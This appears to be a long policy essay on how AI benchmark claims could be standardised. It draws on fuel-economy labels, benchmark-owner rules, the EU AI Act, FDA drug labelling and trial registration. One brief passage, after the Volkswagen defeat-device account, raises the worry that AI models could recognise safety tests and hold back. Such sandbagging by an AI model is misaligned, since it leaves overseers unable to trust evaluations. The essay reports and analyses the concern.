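A car that gets 26 miles per gallon instead of 27 uses about 17 extra gallons over 12,000 miles, which costs a typical owner little. Across 900,000 cars, though, that is more than 15 million gallons a year, and the authorities treated the shortfall as serious. Hyundai and Kia agreed in 2013 to pay owners up to $395 million. In 2014 they paid a $100 million civil penalty, then the largest under the Clean Air Act, and gave up greenhouse gas credits worth more than $200 million.

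Ford's mistake was closer to testing one AI model and releasing another. It labeled its C-Max hybrid with the 47 miles per gallon measured on the Fusion Hybrid, a more aerodynamic car with the same engine and transmission. The rules allowed this at the time. Ford cut the C-Max figure to 43 in 2013 and to 40 in 2014.

Europe has a longer record of the gap between official and real fuel consumption. In its *From Laboratory to Road* reports, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with records from more than a million cars. Real consumption was about 8% above the official figure in 2001 and 39% above it in 2017. The gap grew largely because carmakers learned to use the wide latitude the old European test gave them, for example over the car's weight and tyres. They also had more reason to do so as governments tied taxes and fleet-wide limits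 to the official figure.

The European Union phased in a stricter test from 2017, and the gap shrank to about 8%. By 2022 it had grown again, to about 14% for German cars with combustion engines, according to the same group. Carmakers seem to have started adapting to the new test.

Volkswagen cheated on pollution tests rather than mileage tests. Its engineers wrote software, known as a defeat device, that used signals such as steering wheel position to detect a laboratory test and then switched on the car's full emissions controls. On the road, the software reduced those controls, and the cars released up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. American regulators announced the violation in 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University had measured emissions from cars driven on ordinary roads. The FTC sued Volkswagen in 2016 for advertising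 the cars as "clean diesel". The scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion.

Regulators would not have caught Volkswagen with laboratory tests alone, however often they repeated them, because its cars were programmed to recognise the tests. People worry that AI models could also recognise a safety test and hold back, although a model could learn to do this without any engineer intending it.

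New cars in Europe must now also carry a device that records how much fuel they burn on the road, and the European Commission collects the readings unless the owner refuses. In the first results, published in 2024 for cars registered in 2021, petrol cars used about 24% more fuel than their official figures and diesels about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures, mainly because owners charged them far less often than the test assumed. That gap could arise without any carmaker cheating. The EU has since begun to correct the test's assumption about charging.

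### Benchmark owners as private regulators

Industry groups own the best-known computer benchmarks and set rules for how companies may quote the scores, since no government agency defines a common test for computers. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) has done this for database systems since the late 1980s, and its members are mostly the companies whose products it tests. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) does the same for processors and servers.

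MLCommons, an AI industry association, owns MLPerf, which measures how fast hardware trains and runs AI models, and AILuminate, which grades the safety of chatbots. The ARC Prize Foundation began certifying scores on its reasoning puzzles because, it said, developers and other outsiders often use different data and prompts to produce their scores.

The rules below come from TPC's *Policies v6.20*, SPEC's fair-use rules as updated in May 2026, MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* and *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, and ARC Prize's testing policy.

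| Benchmark | What a company has to write | Sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TPC | An "as of" date and a link to each official result. For an altered test, "Derived from" before the benchmark's name and a statement that the results are not comparable with official ones | Fines of $500 to $10,000, a press release, expulsion |
| SPEC | The source and the date of retrieval. A clear mark, such as "(est)", on estimates. For results that break the test rules, SPEC recommends "(nc)", for non-compliant | The rules mention penalties but do not list them |
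| MLPerf | "Unverified" next to each score that MLCommons has not reviewed, and "Result not verified by MLCommons Association" | Removal within three business days, a public statement, a bar on submitting results, a permanent non-compliant mark |
| AILuminate | The full benchmark name, version, language and date of retrieval. Companies may not publish unofficial results at all | None listed |
| ARC-AGI | For unverified results, the data used, the test method, and a statement that ARC Prize did not verify them. The badge may appear only beside verified scores | Removal of the score, a public notice, exclusion that can be permanent |

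The MLCommons and TPC rules directly address problems that advertising law handles slowly. MLCommons lets companies compare MLPerf results only with compatible MLPerf results, and a comparison must identify differences in version, category and number of chips. If one score is verified and another isn't, a footnote must warn that the unverified one may rest on different methods. TPC requires that someone "knowledgeable, but not expert" be able to verify a claim from public information, a standard many AI launch charts would fail.

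Benchmark owners let companies make silly comparisons as long as they are accurate. In one of SPEC's invented examples, a company claims the best score among computers "with Art Deco paint". SPEC would allow this because readers can see what the company is comparing. Claiming the best score "among industry-leading servers" would break the rules because nobody can tell which servers count.

In August 2009 Oracle ran advertisements in the *Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* claiming "Sun + Oracle is Faster" and comparing itself with a published IBM result on a TPC benchmark. Oracle promised to announce its own result on 14 October. TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009) announced a fine and an order to stop the advertisement, because Oracle had no official result when it made the claim. That October Oracle published a result of more than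 7.6 million transactions a minute, beating IBM's roughly 6.1 million. The earlier claim was still a violation even though it turned out to be true, as is the case under the FTC's substantiation rule.

The TPC fined Oracle $10,000, far less than the price of a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal*, according to CIO's *Oracle fined by TPC over benchmarking claims*. The public reprimand probably hurt Oracle more. Under the TPC's current policy, the fine for a major violation is at most $2,000 unless the member has committed another within four years.

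In 2020 Nvidia announced that its systems had run a TPC data-analysis benchmark 37 times faster than the previous record holder. The TPC found that Nvidia had changed the test and never submitted official results, according to Datanami's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021). Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said it was working with the TPC to submit official results.

In 2024, SPEC took the stronger step of invalidating more than 2,600 results it had already published for Intel's Xeon processors, because Intel's compiler contained an optimisation aimed at one workload in the benchmark, according to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. (This was separate from the compiler that the FTC objected to in 2009.) The programs ran as fast as Intel had reported, but buyers could not expect the same speed from other software. Similarly, an AI developer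 that tunes a model for a benchmark's question format can raise its score without improving it as much on other tasks.

Benchmark owners have limited authority because it rests on membership, software licences and trademarks. TPC can require its members to follow its rules but can only ask others to do so. Trademark law generally lets anyone use a name to refer truthfully to the thing it names, so an owner may be unable to stop an outsider from accurately reporting an unofficial score unless the outsider accepted a licence that forbids it.

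AILuminate's ban on unofficial results stops companies from advertising flattering scores on the practice test. If the ban is enforceable, it could also do harm, because it stops researchers who run the practice test on a company's chatbot from publishing a bad score. The same system grades the online practice test and the official one, so developers can prepare for the grader in advance.

Money can influence what a benchmark's owner tests and how. MLCommons reviews MLPerf results only for its members and approved test partners. ARC Prize's donors include AI companies. The foundation discloses them, promises that they have no influence, and has an outside academic panel review its methods. It also limits which models it tests. Its policy caps each run at $10,000 and calls for a single run, so random variation between runs affects the score. GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 runs cost about $19,000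 and $26,000, so the foundation either made an exception or applies the cap differently from the written policy.

Most benchmarks in an AI launch table have no comparable rules for reporting results. Researchers put GPQA and SWE-bench online for anyone to use, and nobody is responsible for objecting when a developer runs only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified or compares scores from different setups.

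### Would a mileage label work for AI?

An AI equivalent of the mileage label, based on a common test, should inform buyers better than figures developers choose themselves, provided four conditions hold. Buyers must use the product consistently enough for a test to imitate that use. One quantity must matter to most buyers. It must be hard for developers to raise the score without improving the product. Some organization must be able to repeat the test and act if its result differs from the developer's.

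A standard test assumes that people's use of the product stays stable. Driving changes slowly, and the EPA has kept its city and highway test schedules for about half a century. But people use a general-purpose chatbot to write code, translate letters and ask about rashes, and the mix changes with each new model. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which models passed human performance within 18 months of its release. The assumption fails for general-purpose models, though it holds for narrow products such as transcription software.

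Fuel economy matters to nearly every car buyer because nearly all of them pay for fuel. Buyers of AI care about different things, such as correct code, few invented facts or a low price, and no formula for combining these would suit everyone. No single figure therefore works for general-purpose models, though a narrow product may have one error rate that matters most. Even cars need more than one label, and American buyers see crash-test ratings separately from mileage.

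**A test that is hard to train for.** The EPA can publish every second of its driving schedule because knowing the schedule doesn't make an engine burn much less fuel. But an AI developer that knows a benchmark's questions can train a model on the answers. A benchmark is therefore hard to train for only if its questions stay secret and change often, and the European cars suggest that even then it becomes easier over time.

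Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping a benchmark's questions secret and renewing them regularly, because publishing them ruins the benchmark. They also recommend independent governance, public funding and open procedures, which make a benchmark more trustworthy.

Esposito and Zhang argue for public money because private benchmark makers invest too little. If a maker captures a fifth of the value that a better benchmark creates, it will stop spending when the next dollar brings it only one dollar, though the public would gain five. Costs also rise as models improve, because fewer people can write questions that still separate the best models. The evidence for that scarcity comes from micro1, a labour platform for such experts, so it may reflect one company's prices more than the whole market, but the theoretical argument does not depend on it.

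Common tests and standard labels depend on a body that can retest products. Retesting is easier for AI than for cars in one respect, because a tester can reach the product over the internet instead of buying one and shipping it to the EPA's lab in Michigan. But the developer can change the model after the test, and it controls the safeguards and effort settings. The test's owner and the developer also have to agree on terms. ARC Prize, for example, refused to run its verified test on Claude Fable 5 because of data retention. The EPA doesn't need a carmaker's consent, and it can force a carmaker to change a label. No American agency has that power over AI benchmark scores, so AI meets this condition technically but not legally.

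Facial recognition comes close to meeting all four. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose rankings the FTC cited against IntelliVision, runs vendors' software on its own computers using photographs the vendors never see. It reports how often the software misses a true match at a fixed rate of false matches. Participation is voluntary, but a vendor that joins does not choose the test or the setup.

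For general-purpose models, Europe's fuel monitors may be a better precedent than the window label. Developers already hold records of what people ask their models, and they could publish error rates for a random sample of real use instead of a fixed test. But chatbots have no equivalent of a fuel gauge for errors, so the developer or its own model would initially have to judge each answer. Sampling real conversations also raises privacy problems that fuel readings do not.

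### Accuracy declarations under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will soon require "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score credit or grade exams, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Providers will have to declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect the accuracy a customer should expect.

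The maximum fine for breaking these rules is the same as for misleading the AI Office. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties to December 2027 for most of these uses and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices. Article 15 would apply to a company that built a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model, but not to the scores in the model's launch post, because the model is not high-risk in itself.

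Like the mileage rules, Article 15 requires a published figure, but it sets no common test, so the provider chooses the metric and the test data. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, sells a tool for screening job applications and declares "94% accuracy". A customer receives 1,000 applications, 60 of them from suitable people. A tool that rejected everybody would judge 940 of them correctly, so it would also be 94% accurate. The customer needs to know how many of the 60 the tool would find and how many unsuitable people it would let through.

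Article 15 of the EU's AI Act directs the Commission to work with metrology (measurement science) and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations to write technical standards for the act, including one on accuracy. They missed the original 2025 deadline, and no common method for measuring the accuracy of high-risk systems appears to be in force as of early December 2026.

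Even a finished standard will probably tell providers how to choose and report a metric instead of fixing one test for each use, because the uses vary so much. A hiring tool in Finland and an exam grader in Portugal, for example, need different tests. Customers could then check how a provider got its figure, but they might still struggle to compare two products.

### Voluntary cards and a falling index

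Researchers have tried to standardise what AI developers report about whichever tests they run, without requiring a common test. Two of these projects have nearly the same name.

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short summary card for each model in *EvalCards*. They reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and found that readers often can't reproduce results, find and understand them, or hold anyone responsible for them. The card lists each ability tested, the benchmark, the metric, the score and how testers prompted the model. It also has space for safety results and for risk assessments by named outsiders. A developer would publish a procedure for challenging its claims, with a responsible team and deadlines for a response.

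The researchers filled in trial cards for openly available models. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 63 languages and 11 capability benchmarks. The spaces for safety results and outside risk assessments are marked "N.A." A reader can spot these omissions at a glance, which is hard in a 200-page system card.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database of about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and flags missing information. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacks at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' entries gave none of the basic settings,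 while the outsiders' entries gave 16.6% of them on average.

Some of this gap may come from the database, which can miss a setting that a developer disclosed in a footnote or an appendix. Academic papers also omit test details. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of papers that tested language models stated when the test took place.

The database's most useful finding is that results are seldom checked. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than 5%. The 5% cut-off makes no allowance for chance, and a score of 80% on a 200-question test has a margin of error of more than 5 points. But chance is unlikely to explain all 94 differences, since organisations also used different settings. Reuel and colleagues give no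 grades and set no pass mark. They only show what is missing, so a developer that ignores the cards risks nothing but its reputation.

Reputation has been a weak incentive for AI companies to disclose information so far. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their products. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

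The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies that disclose little, including xAI, which scored 14. But scores also fell for several companies that appeared in both years: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. New questions may explain the smaller drops, but probably not the largest. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so it was possible to answer the questions.

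The researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Developers would probably treat a voluntary card the same way, filling in enough to avoid embarrassment.

The index also covered whether companies measure and disclose how much their training data overlaps with the benchmarks they report. None of the 13, not even IBM, did so adequately. This is a serious gap for any common test because outsiders usually can't inspect the training data for contamination.

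## Approved and balanced claims: what drug labelling teaches

While the US government tells carmakers how to measure one number, it controls far more of what a drug company may claim. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug and its label before the company can sell it. The company's promotion must then agree with the label, and its advertising must present risks as well as benefits.

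### From trials to a label

A drug company sends the FDA its trial plan, called a protocol, before giving the drug to patients, and sends the results afterwards, usually with data for each patient. Since 1962 federal law has required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled trials. FDA statisticians often redo the company's analysis using the outcome named in the protocol, so they can tell if the company has switched to a more flattering one. If the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use, the FDA approves the drug for that use, known as its indication, and agrees on the label's wording with the company.

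Here, "label" means a document for doctors that can run to dozens of pages, not just the sticker on the bottle. The FDA rule *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) set its present layout. Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers food and drugs, lists the sections and their order in *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* (21 CFR 201.57, 2017). The label opens with a half-page of highlights, followed by any boxed warning, the indications, the dose, the contraindications (reasons not to take the drug), warnings, side effects and the clinical studies.

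The Code of Federal Regulations' *Labeling Requirements for Prescription Drugs and/or Insulin* requires companies to update a label when new information shows it to be inaccurate. It also bans implied claims that lack adequate evidence. In a label's section on side effects, companies usually warn doctors not to compare the rates directly with those from another drug's trials, because trial conditions differ so much. AI launch tables routinely compare results obtained under different conditions.

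An approved label can leave out what a patient would most want to know. *Lost in Transmission* (2009), by the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, describes the case of the sleeping pill Lunesta. FDA reviewers had found that people who took it fell asleep about 15 minutes sooner and slept about 37 minutes longer than people on a placebo. The label stated that the drug worked better than placebo but left out those numbers.

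### Claims that go beyond the label

Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, a practice known as off-label use, but companies generally may not promote it for them. Companies also want to make claims about the approved use that the label doesn't contain, such as how quickly the drug starts to work. In guidance published in June 2018, the FDA (2018) explained how it decides whether such a claim is consistent with the label. FDAnews' *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Medical Product Communications* (2018) summarises the guidance as a test with three factors:

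- whether the claim describes the same conditions of use as the label, including the illness, the patients and the dose;
- whether it changes the balance of risks and benefits in a way that could harm patients;
- whether patients could still use the drug safely and effectively by following the label's directions.

A claim that is consistent with a drug's approved labelling can rest on weaker evidence than the FDA demands for approval, though the study must be scientifically appropriate and statistically sound, and the company should disclose the study's limitations. A company whose drug is approved only for adults could not advertise results in children on this basis.

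*FDA Finalizes Product Communications Guidances* (Mezher, 2018) reports that the FDA wrote the guidance after a series of court losses and settlements over off-label promotion and free speech. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), for example, a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a sales representative who had promoted a drug for unapproved uses, because prosecutors had treated his speech itself as the crime. So although the FDA approves drugs, its broad powers over claims about them have limits.

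### Fair balance

The US rule on prescription drug advertisements, 21 CFR 202.1, prohibits advertisements that are false or misleading about side effects, contraindications or effectiveness. It also requires "fair balance", which an advertisement lacks if it presents effectiveness in greater scope, depth or detail than the rule allows compared with the risks. The risks don't need as much space as the benefits, but the company can't hide them in small type.

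The FDA's rule also lists 33 ways an advertisement can mislead, by the count of the trade magazine MM+M. Several of them describe practices in AI launch posts almost exactly.

| How a drug advertisement can mislead | A similar practice with AI figures |
| --- | --- |
| It uses comparative test data to suggest that one drug is better, without substantial evidence | Scores from two different test setups in one row |
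| It uses results from doses other than those on the label | The score of an experimental variant that customers can't download |
| It implies that a study covers wider experience than it does | A multiple-choice science score labelled "graduate-level reasoning" |
| It gives an average without the range of variation around it | A one-point lead with no margin of error |
| It distorts differences with a table or graph | A bar chart whose axis starts at 75% |
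| It makes risks less prominent or readable than benefits | Scores in the launch chart and safety results only in the system card |

The rule treats the first three as always misleading and the last three as possibly misleading, depending on the advertisement. It is stricter about numbers than ordinary advertising law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an advertisement for a new drug may include a quantitative statement of safety or effectiveness only if the FDA has approved that statement as part of the label.

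Balance is difficult on television because a 60-second commercial is too short for a whole drug label. Under guidance from the late 1990s, a company may state only the major risks if it makes "adequate provision" for viewers to find the rest, for example on a website or by telephone. The FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023) added standards for presenting the major risks. The Cohen Healthcare Law Group's *FDA Guidance on Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* explains that the voice reading them must be at least as easy to understand as the rest of the commercial, and that the same words must appear on screen at the same time. Distracting pictures and music are also prohibited.

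Social media posts can break drug advertising rules, just as commercials can. In 2015 Kim Kardashian recommended the morning sickness drug Diclegis in a paid Instagram post that mentioned no risks. The FDA sent the drug's maker, Duchesnay, a warning letter, and Kardashian published a corrected post that included the risks.

In September 2025 the FDA announced a tougher approach to consumer drug advertising. *FDA Regulation of DTC Drug Advertising* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, lists "aggressive" enforcement, more oversight of social media and a plan to close what the agency calls the adequate provision loophole. As of early December 2026, no final rule closing it appears to be in force. The FDA said it had sent one warning letter about drug advertising in 2023 and none in 2024, so its detailed rules had gone largely unenforced before the announcement.

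The rules seem better at removing falsehoods than at removing misleading impressions. Faerber and Kreling (2014) assessed the main claims in television commercials for prescription drugs broadcast between 2008 and 2010, and rated 43% as true, 2% as false and 55% as potentially misleading. Those ratings involve judgment, and the FDA might not have objected to many of the claims rated potentially misleading.

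### Scientific exchange

Researchers have to be able to discuss drugs that the FDA hasn't approved. Under 21 CFR 312.7, a company may not promote an experimental drug as safe or effective, but the rule expressly allows the "full exchange of scientific information", including in newspapers. The FDA looks at the context and content of a communication to decide whether it is promotion or scientific exchange. Drug companies therefore usually separate the medical staff who answer doctors' scientific questions from the sales staff.

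In January 2025, the FDA issued more detailed guidance on sharing scientific information about unapproved uses of approved products. A company may share sound studies of such uses with doctors, but not with the general public. It should state clearly that the FDA has not approved the use, describe the study's limitations, and supply the approved label. It should also keep this material separate from its promotion and avoid persuasive marketing techniques. For example, a company can send a cardiologist a full journal article, but shouldn't print the article's best figure on a promotional gift.

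AI developers rarely keep promotion separate from research. The launch post, system card and research findings often appear on the same website on the same day, with links between them. American courts already treat scientific articles less strictly than the sales brochures that quote them, so a developer that kept prices and slogans out of a research post would have a stronger defence if someone challenged a figure in it. But the FDA's line between promotion and research works partly because the agency can compare a company's claims with an approved label. AI models have no such label, so a developer can move the line by describing an advertisement as research.

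### Trials that journals never published

The best evidence for requiring companies to hand over all their results comes from antidepressant trials. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs. Companies had to register trials with the FDA to use them for approval, so the reviews included trials that were never published in a journal. The researchers then searched the literature for each trial and compared any published conclusion with the FDA's.

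| FDA's reading of the trial | Trials | Published with a matching conclusion | Published as positive | Unpublished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | (same) | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Turner and colleagues compared published antidepressant trials with the FDA's reviews. Of the 51 trials in journals, 48 (94%) looked positive, but the FDA judged only 38 of the 74 registered trials (51%) positive. The published articles also made the drugs look about 32% more effective on average than the FDA's data did. Each drug still beat placebo when the researchers combined the FDA's data, so the articles exaggerated a real benefit. The researchers couldn't tell whether the companies had held back manuscripts or the journals had rejected them.

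Nobody could do the same study for AI models. The FDA's files supplied the full list of trials, but no outside body holds a list of every test a developer has run on a model.

### Registration and its limits

In 2007 Congress passed a law to address trials missing from the public record. It requires companies and universities to register most drug trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and usually to post results within a year of finishing their main measurements. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day.

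DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the trials, and either on time or late for 64%. Companies had a better reporting record than universities and hospitals. The government had not fined anyone.

Registration by itself also doesn't stop researchers from changing their measurements, because somebody has to compare the article with the registered plan. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. Only nine reported their outcomes correctly. Together, the others dropped 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. The researchers wrote to the journals about the discrepancies, but the journals published fewer than half of their letters.

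Trial reporting seems to have become more honest since registration began, despite poor compliance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Researchers in the later trials had to name that outcome in advance, so they could not choose it after seeing the results. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things also changed, such as the quality of ordinary care that comparison groups received.

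Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study for four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, compared with about 10% for the older drugs, and had exaggerated the drugs' effects about half as much. Despite this substantial improvement, the FDA still had a more accurate picture of these drugs than anyone who relied on journals.

### The drug facts box

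Schwartz and Woloshin also tested whether ordinary people could use the numbers if a company presented them plainly. They designed a one-page "drug facts box" that compares what happened to patients who took a drug with what happened to those who didn't. With Gilbert Welch, they ran two randomised trials with American adults, published as *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009). Everyone received drug advertisements, with the box for one group and the usual page of small print for the other.

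In one trial, participants compared two heartburn drugs, one of which worked much better. Of those who saw the box, 70% recognised this, compared with 8% of the control group. When asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68% of the box group and 31% of the control group chose the better one. The other trial included a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Of those who saw the box, 72% correctly stated how much the statin reduced the risk, compared with 9% of the control group. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

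The trials used questionnaires about hypothetical choices, so they don't show whether the box would change what patients take. Still, few label changes have such strong evidence behind them. A panel of FDA advisers backed the box in 2009, and Congress told the agency in 2010 to consider it. The FDA reported back that it needed more research and has not adopted the box.

### Source attributes in hospital software

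American hospitals briefly had something close to a mandatory label for AI. In December 2023, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) announced a rule known as HTI-1, which covered federally certified electronic health record software. Hospitals need this software for some Medicare programmes. A "predictive decision support intervention" is a tool in the software that predicts something about a patient, such as the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. From January 2025, software developers that supplied such a tool had to show users 31 "source attributes" for it.

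According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, the attributes included the tool's developer, funding, intended use, out-of-scope uses, training data, validation, performance, known risks and monitoring plans. Developers also had to write the attributes in plain language and manage the tool's risks. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

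A widely used sepsis tool shows why a hospital would want to know how a vendor tested its product. Epic, the largest American supplier of health record software, reported that its sepsis model scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a standard measure, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and got 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Under HTI-1, the hospital could have looked up how Epic tested the model before switching on the alerts, though the rule didn't require the government to check Epic's figures.

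In December 2025, ASTP/ONC, the health technology office within HHS that wrote the rule, proposed withdrawing most of it in a package called HTI-5 (ASTP/ONC, 2025). The office argued that clinicians lacked the time or technical background to read the attributes. It knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened, recorded or changed one. It had estimated that better choices of sepsis tools could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but now believed the expected benefits were not appearing. Another reason for the proposal was a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to AI.

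The lack of public evidence is a weak argument for removing the requirement. The claim that clinicians don't read the attributes came from software vendors, who bore the cost of providing them, and hospitals have no reason to publish how often staff open a page. The requirement was also less than a year old when the office proposed to remove it. The office's stronger argument is that a nurse on a night shift won't stop to read 31 fields, which is very likely true. But many of the attributes were more useful to the committee that decides whether a hospital buys or switches on a tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a site about AI in medicine, reports that most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal and that some made this point.

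The office finalised HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. It had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification requirements but removed 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It rewrote seven others, including the one covering source attributes. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that developers no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date or manage the tools' risks under the programme. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The office estimates that the whole package will save $1.55 billion.

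Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so and to keep records of how often staff overrule an AI tool. For example, records from a Medicare trial of AI in approving treatments show that human reviewers in Texas overturned about 58% of the cases the AI had not approved. The AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after reviewers checked the rest. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for the records.

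### The FDA's sample model card

The rules for medical devices are a better match for drug labelling, because the FDA reviews many devices before sale. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on devices that contain AI, with a sample model card that manufacturers could adapt. The sample has fields for the device's intended use, version, the data behind the model, test performance, and known risks and limitations. The FDA recommends the card but doesn't require it, and the agency does not appear to have finalised the guidance.

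The sample looks like the system cards that AI developers write for general-purpose models, but a device manufacturer also has to give the FDA its evidence. A reviewer with the test report could catch an inflated accuracy figure on the card. The card is also written for one intended use, such as finding signs of a stroke on a scan, so a reader can judge whether the tests fit that use.

### Registering tests before running them

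AI developers could borrow from drug regulation without waiting for an approved label, by registering tests in advance, reporting every run, and presenting risks as prominently as scores.

Registration would prevent a developer from choosing its benchmarks after seeing the results. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and the developer tries both on 20 unrelated benchmarks. If luck alone gives each benchmark a 5% chance of showing a "significant" improvement, the chance that at least one does is

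1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If a developer ran 20 benchmarks and its launch post reported only the one that succeeded, the post would resemble the antidepressant literature, in which many unfavourable trials went unpublished. If the developer had registered its list of benchmarks in advance, readers would notice that the other 19 were missing. OpenAI published no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its test of professional work, and with a registered list readers would know whether it had planned to run that test.

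However, registration is easier to cheat on in AI than in drug trials, because a developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score and register the test the next morning. A company can hardly do this in secret with a drug trial, which needs patients, hospitals and an ethics committee. A better commitment would be a standing promise to report the same benchmarks in the same setup for every release. Benchmark owners that keep their questions secret could also publish a log of every official attempt.

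### Reporting every run

Developers run thousands of tests while they build a model, and few of the results would interest outsiders. Drug law handles a similar problem partly by exempting most phase 1 trials, the small early ones that mainly check for safety, from registration and reporting. An equivalent rule for AI could exempt experiments during training but cover every run of the release version, or of a close variant, on any benchmark the developer mentions publicly. Larkfield, the invented developer, ran a cyberattack test four times and published three low scores. Under this rule, it would also have had to publish the fourth score, 62%, or explain why it had discarded that run.

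The record of ClinicalTrials.gov suggests that such a duty would achieve little on its own. Sponsors missed the deadline for most trials even though the website made every late trial visible and the law allowed large fines. A developer's missing runs would be harder to spot because nobody outside the company would know they existed.

### Putting risks beside scores

Fair balance may be the easiest practice for AI developers to adopt, because they control their own launch posts. A developer would present the main known failures in the same place and type size as the main scores. The evidence for the drug facts box suggests giving both as counts, beside those for a realistic alternative. Suppose Larkfield sold its model Nimbus to hospitals to draft the letters patients take home. An invented box might look like this:

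| Out of 1,000 letters | Doctors write them alone | Doctors check Nimbus's drafts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ready on the day the patient leaves | 620 | 910 |
| Contain a wrong drug or dose | 14 | 11 |
| Leave out an allergy | 3 | 9 |

A sales team would quote only the top row. A hospital that saw all three rows could decide to add a separate allergy check. The counts in the bottom row are small enough that the difference might be due to chance, so Larkfield would have to run a larger test or admit the uncertainty.

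Deciding which risks belong in the box is harder. For a drug, they come from the label, which the FDA helps determine. An AI developer that wrote its own list could mention its model's rare spelling mistakes and leave out its invented lab results.

### One indication, one version, one agency

Almost everything on a drug label depends on the indication, the use for which the drug is approved. Severe nausea might be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in a hay fever tablet, because whether a risk is worth taking depends on the benefit. A general-purpose model has no indication, and by the standards of drug law nearly all of its uses would be off-label.

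Developers and the companies that build on their models could narrow the problem by stating which uses they tested. The FDA's three factors would then be useful even without FDA oversight. Suppose Larkfield's system card describes Nimbus as a coding assistant whose work a programmer reviews. The claim that Nimbus "fixes a typical bug in four minutes" fits that use, provided Larkfield measured it under those conditions. The claim that Nimbus can run a bank's payment system unattended describes a different use with a greater chance of harm, and the card's advice to review the code wouldn't protect the bank.

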